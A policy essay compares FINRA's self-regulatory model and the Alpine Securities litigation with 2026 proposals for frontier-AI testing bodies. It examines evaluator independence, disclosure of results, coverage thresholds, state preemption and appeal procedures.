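A brokerage firm can't lawfully trade for the public unless it is a FINRA member, so expulsion usually closes it. Expulsion was therefore the central issue in FINRA's long dispute with Alpine Securities, a firm in Salt Lake City.

AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority* reports that in March 2022 a FINRA panel found that Alpine had misused customers' money and charged unfair prices. The panel ordered that the firm be expelled, pay more than $2.3 million in compensation and stop the violations immediately. Alpine appealed to the National Adjudicatory Council. While that appeal was pending, FINRA began a faster proceeding to expel the firm. It alleged more than 35,000 violations of the order to stop, involving more than $4 million in unreasonable charges.

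Under the fast procedure, Alpine could have lost its business before the SEC reviewed the case. In November 2024 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled that FINRA could not carry out such an expulsion until the SEC had reviewed it. The ruling rests on the private nondelegation doctrine, which allows a private body to help a government agency regulate only if the agency keeps control of the final decision. The SEC would have little control over an expulsion if it reviewed the case only after the firm had closed.

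Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024) explains that all three judges agreed on that point, but two refused to stop FINRA's proceedings altogether. The dissenter, Justin Walker, would have barred FINRA from enforcing the law against Alpine at all. The ruling was preliminary, based on Alpine's likelihood of winning.

The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's case on 2 June 2025, and FINRA filed a rule change the same day, according to Carlton Fields' *FINRA Raises Curtain on Limits to Membership Expulsion and Denial*. Fast-track expulsions and similar sanctions against firms now take effect only after the SEC finishes its review or the firm gives up its right to one. FINRA can still expel a firm that consents, as Reid & Rudiger did in its settlement.

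In April 2026 a lower-court judge, Beryl Howell, dismissed the rest of Alpine's lawsuit. She held that FINRA is a private organisation, so the president has no constitutional authority over its staff. She also held that FINRA's powers are lawful because it "is subordinate to the SEC", which can rewrite its rules at any time and review its penalties. Howell ruled that the claim to a jury trial belonged in an appeals court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers' Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026).

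Alpine plans to appeal. Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality* quotes Dochtor Kennedy, a lawyer for brokers in other cases, who calls SEC review "symbolic at best" because the SEC relies heavily on evidence gathered by FINRA. InvestmentNews' *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts* (2026) reports that in June another appeals court upheld FINRA's power over a firm's owner who had never registered with it, but raised doubts about trying such cases without a jury.

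For now, then, a private regulator probably can't use a fast procedure to force an unwilling firm out of business before a government agency has reviewed the decision. A firm that is cheating its customers can therefore continue until that review is finished. Quick government review would limit this harm without giving a private body the final decision.

Howell's ruling also limits how far private status can protect a testing body from politics. A president can't dismiss FINRA's chief executive but, after *Trump v. Slaughter*, can very probably dismiss the SEC commissioners who approve FINRA's rules and review its penalties. Less SEC control would make FINRA more independent of the president but weaken the legal basis for its powers.

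### Where the comparison with AI fails

FINRA supervises thousands of firms, while only a handful of developers train frontier models. FINRA loses little income when an average brokerage closes, but a testing body funded equally by three developers would lose a third of its income if one left. Elections would also mean little, because each of the largest developers could expect a permanent seat. Rule 4111 depends on comparing a firm with many similar ones, and no testing body could calculate a meaningful average from three or four companies.

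Testing AI models is also very different from examining brokers. An examiner who suspects churning can count the trades, add up the commissions and compare them with what the customer wanted. Most misconduct by brokers leaves records like these, and it happens often enough for FINRA to learn from past cases. AI testers have no settled method for deciding whether a model is dangerous, and the Council on Foreign Relations article points out that models outgrow the benchmarks. FINRA made serious mistakes with Spartan even though it only had to count events and read financial reports, so an AI body would need at least as much outside checking.

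FINRA can demand records and testimony from its members and punish those who refuse. According to the same article, AI evaluators usually get access one release at a time, under confidentiality agreements and at the developer's discretion.

Finally, a statute backs FINRA and the SEC oversees it. Kahn notes that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them. That authority concerns securities, and the SEC has no particular expertise in biological weapons or cyberattacks. Congress would probably have to pass a new law before an AI body could have powers like FINRA's.

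The Standards Authority, as its three founders planned it in September, would have neither the statute nor the agency. It could expel a developer without raising the problem in Alpine's case, because the developer could keep selling its models, but the developer could also ignore it for that reason. If Congress later required the authority's approval for every frontier release, a refusal could keep a company out of the market, and the courts would probably want a government agency to have the final say.

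## What the proposed AI testing bodies would provide

FINRA's safeguards are based on a statute, detailed by-laws and years of court rulings. The 2026 AI plans are a few months old and mostly a few pages long, so they leave out many of the details that caused trouble at FINRA.

Developers wrote three of the five main plans. Hassabis describes a standards body in a short essay. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework is longer, but parts of it list options for legislators to choose from. OpenAI's blueprint of 2 June, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), would make CAISI a permanent institution that tests the most capable models before release. The fourth plan, the Standards Authority, is known only from press reports.

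The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the only one of the five drafted as law. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to license independent verification organisations (IVOs), and would require each of the largest developers to hire one. According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the bill, H.R. 9925, which went to two House committees on 23 July.

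In June, Google published its own plan for a Frontier AI Regulatory Organization (FARO), which resembles the body Hassabis proposed. Tech Policy Press reports that companies would fund FARO and govern it jointly with independent members, under the supervision of a federal agency. That agency could be the Commerce, Treasury or Energy department, according to New Project Media's *Google white paper outlines regulatory path for AI energy infrastructure*. A Lawfare contributor suggested a FINRA-style body in April, before any of the companies did.

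| | Hassabis | Standards Authority | Anthropic | OpenAI | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Board including independent technical experts; who appoints them is not specified | Names under discussion; terms not specified | A government agency; its leadership is not specified | CAISI's director, who reports to a cabinet member; term not specified | Under Secretary appointed by the commerce secretary; term not specified |
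| Funding | Mostly industry | Not specified | Government or pooled funding for evaluators, as options | Congress funds CAISI; developers hire auditors | Developers hire IVOs and auditors |
| Who picks the evaluator | The body tests models itself, with federal agencies | Not specified | The developer, with random assignment as an option | CAISI does the pre-release test; developers pick their auditors | The developer, from a licensed list |
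| Published results | Not specified | Not specified | The evaluator publishes its own review | The developer discloses the findings and its response | The developer publishes a redacted report |
| Power to stop a release | Yes, once testing is compulsory | Not specified | Yes, as an option | No | Only through an emergency order |
| Appeals by developers | Not specified | Not specified | Fast court review, as an option | Not specified | Hearing, then court, for emergency orders |
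| Academics and civil society | Seats for technical experts; none specified for civil society | Not specified | Advice on which developers to cover | Academics help to develop methods | Public comments on regulations; expert panels on licences |
| Smaller developers | Exempt below the frontier; board seats for open-source representatives | Not specified | Exempt below compute and money thresholds | Thresholds not specified | Lighter duties, and no IVO |

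None of the five gives outsiders a way to appeal when a model passes.

### Who could dismiss the person in charge?

None of the plans gives the testing body's leader a fixed term or limits the grounds for dismissal. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress probably couldn't protect the leader from dismissal if the position held much power over developers. Congress could still require the Senate to confirm the Under Secretary, but the bill leaves the appointment to the commerce secretary.

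In an emergency, the commerce secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary before suspending a model, but could ignore the advice. Congress would receive the order within three days, along with any technical assessment it was based on. If the bill also required the secretary to send the Under Secretary's written advice, Congress could see when the secretary had rejected expert advice.

OpenAI wants CAISI's director to report directly to the commerce secretary or another senior cabinet member. That would give CAISI more standing in Washington but could also bring it closer to the official who made Anthropic withdraw two models in June. OpenAI would also let industry researchers serve short tours of duty at CAISI, but it proposes no recusal rules or cooling-off periods. In a line-by-line critique of the blueprint, also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) accepts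 that CAISI can hardly avoid hiring from developers and thinks this is why it needs such rules.

A private board might be harder for a president to control, but Hassabis doesn't specify how many seats the independent experts would hold or who would choose them. He used FINRA as a model but didn't adopt its public majority, so his board could have, for example, two independent experts and ten representatives of developers.

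### Who would choose the evaluator?

Under the FRONTIER Act, each very large developer would hire its own IVO. Only a few companies would count as very large, so an IVO with two clients could lose about half its income by upsetting one of them.

The bill has stricter rules for a second kind of evaluator, the auditor who checks once a year whether a developer has followed its own safety framework. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The bill has no matching rule on payments to IVOs. It leaves their conflicts of interest to regulations that the Under Secretary would have to write within 180 days.

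The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if a model the IVO had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the IVO could show that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. This rule is sensible because it would give IVOs a strong reason to report problems, since staying silent would put their whole business at risk.

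But someone has to discover the IVO's mistake first. The Under Secretary could order extra assessments to reproduce an IVO's findings, and the Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether IVOs were independent enough. Neither provision guarantees that anyone regularly repeats an IVO's tests. In Gujarat, without such re-checks, the threat of losing a certificate did little to keep auditors honest.

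Lawsuits would add little pressure, because the bill makes a licensed IVO almost immune from them. If a model the IVO had assessed caused a catastrophe, victims could sue only over death or serious physical injury. They would have to prove wilful misconduct with clear and convincing evidence, and would lose if the IVO had followed the regulations. Most evaluators might refuse such work without some protection, but the bill could still have made them liable for gross negligence.

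Anthropic goes furthest towards taking the choice of evaluator away from developers. In its framework, it warns of "evaluator shopping" and suggests that agencies rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones, especially in high-stakes cases. It also suggests paying evaluators from a common fund. However, these are options for governments to explore or add, so a legislature could adopt every firm requirement in the framework and still let Anthropic choose its own evaluator.

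Under OpenAI's plan, developers would hire their own annual auditors. Khan doubts that a new industry of private assessors is needed. Governments usually license private assessors when there is too much work for officials to do, but there are only about five frontier laboratories. CAISI could probably start assessing them sooner than a private market could develop, and its staff wouldn't depend on the developers for fees.

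### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would not only measure what a model can do but also judge whether its developer had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The bill defines the risk as acceptable when the model's expected benefits outweigh it. A catastrophe means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes over $1 billion in damage.

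Suppose an IVO estimates that a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of contributing to an attack that kills 50,000 people, which averages 50 deaths a year. If the same model speeds up medical research enough to save 300 lives a year, an IVO that only compared averages would accept the risk. Another IVO might conclude that no company should take a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 50,000 people.

Voters have a good claim to settle this disagreement, but under the bill a private company paid by the developer could settle it instead. The developer would also know most about the model's expected benefits and have strong reason to be optimistic about them. The Under Secretary could fix much of this by setting a maximum level of risk in the regulations. IVOs would then only need to judge whether a developer was below that level, which is closer to Hadfield and Clark's proposal.

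### When the agency disagrees with the evaluator

Anthropic's framework includes an option to limit the agency's discretion. The agency could act only if it found one of four violations:

1. The developer hasn't published the required reports or had the required evaluation.
2. The evaluator wasn't qualified or independent enough.
3. The evaluator had too little time or access.
4. The developer's own risk assessment or the evaluator's report found a significant risk of catastrophe.

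The agency could not act on its own assessment of the risk. This would have made June's order against Anthropic much harder to justify, because officials would have needed an evaluator's report or an admission from the company. But if an evaluator cleared a model and the agency's scientists then discovered that it could help a novice make a pathogen, the agency would have to show that the evaluation was defective or wait for somebody else to confirm the danger.

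The framework also recommends that a government agency eventually be able to do evaluations itself. If the same agency did both jobs, its own report could count as the finding it needed, and the limit would barely constrain it. Legislators who want to keep the limit would have to put the government's evaluators in a separate office.

Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI could recommend changes to a model but couldn't block it. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI doesn't propose a length for the deadline. Suppose it is 30 days and CAISI can finish two evaluations in that time. If five developers submit models in the same month, three could be released without a completed evaluation.

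Khan objects that the requirement is weakest when CAISI is busiest, and suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission. OpenAI's rule does have a legitimate purpose, because without it a government could hold up a company it disliked by never finishing the test. A single extension of, say, 15 days, granted only with published reasons, would address most of that risk.

OpenAI also proposes barring federal agencies from using unevaluated frontier systems. This would give developers that want government contracts some reason to wait for CAISI to finish its evaluation.

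### Who would tell the public?

Under Anthropic's plan, an evaluator would publish its own review. It could disagree with the developer's conclusions and comment on whether the developer had removed too much from the public version of its risk report. It would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise publish its concerns. Of the five plans, this one offers the strongest protection against a developer hiding a bad result.

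Under OpenAI's proposal, the developer would disclose CAISI's findings. Drug companies issued vague press releases after FDA rejections, which is a reason to be wary of this approach. CAISI could easily publish its own summary on the same day.

The FRONTIER Act is in between. The IVO would send its report to the developer and the government at the same time, so the developer couldn't quietly ask for changes to a finished report before the government saw it. The developer would then have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. If the redactions went too far, federal officials and participating state attorneys general, but not researchers or journalists, could ask the Under Secretary to review them. The government's copies would be exempt from freedom of information requests.

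Each IVO would propose its own benchmarks and methods when it applied for a licence, so two developers with similar models could face quite different tests. The bill doesn't require anyone to publish these proposals. The variety in testing might produce better methods, as Hadfield and Clark hope, but it would make favouritism difficult to spot.

### Which developers would escape?

The obligations Anthropic proposes would apply to developers of models that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, if the developer also has more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly research spending. The FRONTIER Act starts at 10²⁶ operations and adds two financial thresholds, both measured over the previous three years.

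- A large developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It would have to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor every year.
- A very large developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. It would also need an IVO.

Anthropic's plan would cover a company that earns $600 million a year from a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, but the bill would not, even if the model turned out to be dangerous.

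The bill's requirement for both revenue and spending also creates a gap. A company could spend $12 billion over three years on an extremely powerful model, use it only internally, and earn $40 million from other work. It would not count as even a large developer, so it would need neither an auditor nor an IVO. Anthropic's plan would cover this company because high spending alone meets the plan's financial condition.

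Scott Franklin, one of the bill's sponsors, defends its narrow scope in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. He says the bill focuses on the handful of companies building the most powerful models and avoids burdening start-ups. That is a fair reason to exempt small companies from audits, but not to exempt a company that has spent $12 billion.

The Under Secretary would review the thresholds at least every two years but could only raise them. If training keeps getting more efficient at the rate Epoch AI estimates, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would need only about 1.2 × 10²⁴ in four years. Developers could then build equally dangerous models far below the threshold, which only Congress could lower. Anthropic would have an agency review its criteria every year and suggests adding a threshold based on what models can do.

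OpenAI gives no figures. Khan compares OpenAI's proposed tests and audits to a tollbooth that a start-up would reach just as it entered the frontier. Khan also points out that nobody can judge the burden until the plan specifies the threshold and who pays.

### What would happen to the states?

The FRONTIER Act would largely stop states from making up for a weak or captured federal body. It would bar them from imposing new duties on developers concerning outside audits, incident reports or transparency about catastrophic risks. Connecticut's pilot of licensed evaluators could therefore conflict with the Act if it required developers to take part.

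The ban has no delayed start date, but large developers would have up to a year to publish a safety framework, and the very largest wouldn't need an IVO until a year after the first suitable one got its licence. Khan warned of a similar gap in OpenAI's plan, which would also override state laws. Congress could avoid the gap by letting each state law stand until the matching federal duty took effect.

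Anthropic opposes overriding state laws unless the federal rules are at least as strong as the strongest measures in its framework. Even then, it would preserve people's rights to sue under state law.

### What outsiders would add

The Council on Foreign Relations article proposes keeping industry money out of the safety specifications and having separate organisations write the specifications, build the shared testing infrastructure and evaluate the models. Companies could fund the infrastructure through MLCommons, an existing AI engineering body. This division looks practical because computing power and test environments probably cost far more than writing standards, so industry could cover most of the cost without gaining any influence over the definition of "safe".

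Hassabis's body would do all three jobs with mostly industry money. But separating the jobs could leave people who never run tests writing specifications that are hard to test. Evaluators could publicly report such problems to the specification writers, who would make the final decision.

The article also raises the question of whether anyone outside the industry would trust the body. Governments in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo may not accept an American organisation funded by American companies. The public may not trust one that studies only the dangers that worry companies and security agencies, and ignores jobs, privacy and inequality. Adding all of these issues would slow the testing body down and give more groups a reason to influence it, so other regulators are better placed to handle them.

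Gadinis would rely heavily on developers' existing safety procedures. An independent board would write a standard for those procedures, and auditors would check whether each company followed it. California has already registered inspectors, but Gadinis points out that they have no written standard to inspect against.

This could start quickly because the largest developers already publish safety frameworks. But the board might copy what the companies already do, and the auditors would then certify it. Independent standards don't guarantee independent auditors. For decades, accounting has had independent standards and auditors paid by the companies they audit, and KPMG still cheated on its inspections.

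Yoshua Bengio, who helped chair work on the EU's code of practice, has asked for a timetable for moving from voluntary to mandatory testing. Hassabis wanted the standards body running by the end of 2026, according to Lawfare, but gave no date for making its tests compulsory. He wrote that compulsory testing "could quickly follow" once the tests prove "effective and robust", but didn't specify who would decide whether they had. If developers had a say, they could keep finding reasons to wait.

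If Congress fixes a date for compulsory testing, the tests may not be ready by then. Congress could set a date but let officials delay it once, for a limited time, if they publish their reasons. Congress did not impose such a condition on the SEC for assigning credit rating agencies, and the idea stalled.

### A start-up disputes its score

Suppose a start-up with 50 employees wants to release an open-weight model. A model counts as frontier if it solves at least 40 of 200 hacking tasks, and this one solves 42. The start-up says three of the successes shouldn't count, because the testers had accidentally left the answers in a file that the model could read. Without those three, the score would be 39.

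Under Hassabis's plan, the dispute would go as follows:

1. **Who tells the start-up?** Presumably the standards body, since it sets the benchmarks and thresholds. It isn't clear how the body would get the model in the first place, since models below the frontier are exempt.
2. **What may it see?** The plan has no answer from this step on. The start-up needs the records of the three disputed tasks, and Hassabis gives it no right to them. In the early years, the existing frontier developers would help to design the tests, so its largest rivals might know more about the questions than it did.
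3. **Who hears the complaint?** Not specified. Hassabis doesn't mention any of FINRA's stages of appeal.
4. **How long does it wait?** Not specified. The review itself can take up to 30 days, and the body might update its tests every quarter. Neither is a deadline for settling a dispute.
5. **Who speaks for the public?** Not specified. Independent experts on the board would help to set the rules, but nobody has a role in the individual case.

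While the system was voluntary, the start-up could ignore the score and release the model. Once testing became compulsory, the model would have to pass the full assessment before release. A model that crosses the frontier threshold can still pass that assessment, so the mistake might delay the start-up by a month and take up a lot of staff time without shutting it out of the whole American market.

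The public could lose more if the start-up won, because a score of 39 would exempt the model and nobody would have to check how dangerous it became once users had removed its safeguards. The model could be dangerous even if the start-up was right about the three tasks.

The same score would have no direct effect under the FRONTIER Act, which classifies models by compute. If the start-up had used 6 × 10²⁵ operations, the bill wouldn't apply to it. If it had used 2 × 10²⁶, it would have to publish a report on the model and tell the government about serious incidents, but it would be too small to need an IVO. The bill has no special procedure for disputing the number of operations, but the start-up could contest the number in court if the government sought a penalty.

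The score could still matter in an emergency. Suppose the start-up used 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and the commerce secretary thinks its results show that criminals could soon use the model to shut down a power grid. The secretary issues a provisional order to stop the release, even though a score of 42 would be weak evidence by itself.

1. **Who tells the start-up?** The secretary, who must normally give it notice and a chance to fix the problem first. If there is no time, the secretary must explain why in writing. The order must describe the risk and the conditions for lifting the restrictions.
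2. **What may it see?** Everything the secretary relied on, once it asks for a hearing. It has ten days to ask. It could then check the three disputed tasks, if the order relied on them.
3. **Who hears the complaint?** The secretary, or a hearing officer whom the secretary chooses. The secretary has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, a term the bill doesn't define. After a final order, the start-up can go to a federal court in Washington, which would overturn the order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.
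4. **How long does it wait?** Up to 30 days for a decision after asking for a hearing. The provisional order ends after 45 days at the latest, unless the secretary has replaced it with a final one. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it any number of times with new findings. The court must set a schedule within ten days, but it has no deadline for ruling.
5. **Who speaks for the public?** The secretary argues for keeping the order, but the bill has no answer if the secretary gives up too easily. It doesn't give outside researchers a right to join the hearing or to object when an order ends.

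Until the secretary issued a final order, the start-up could bring only constitutional claims to court, and could not argue there that the test was wrong. The restrictions on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, so a similar dispute under this bill could again end before a judge examined the evidence. But Anthropic would have had a right to see that evidence, and Congress would have received the order within three days.

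The bill would also make this procedure the government's only way to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so officials couldn't use export controls for that purpose. They might still try by citing another reason, such as stopping foreign companies from copying the model.

If the secretary let the provisional order lapse, Congress would hear about it within seven days, but nobody would have to tell the public. The start-up could then post the model's weights online. A later order could bind the start-up and anyone knowingly working with it, but probably not strangers who had already downloaded them.
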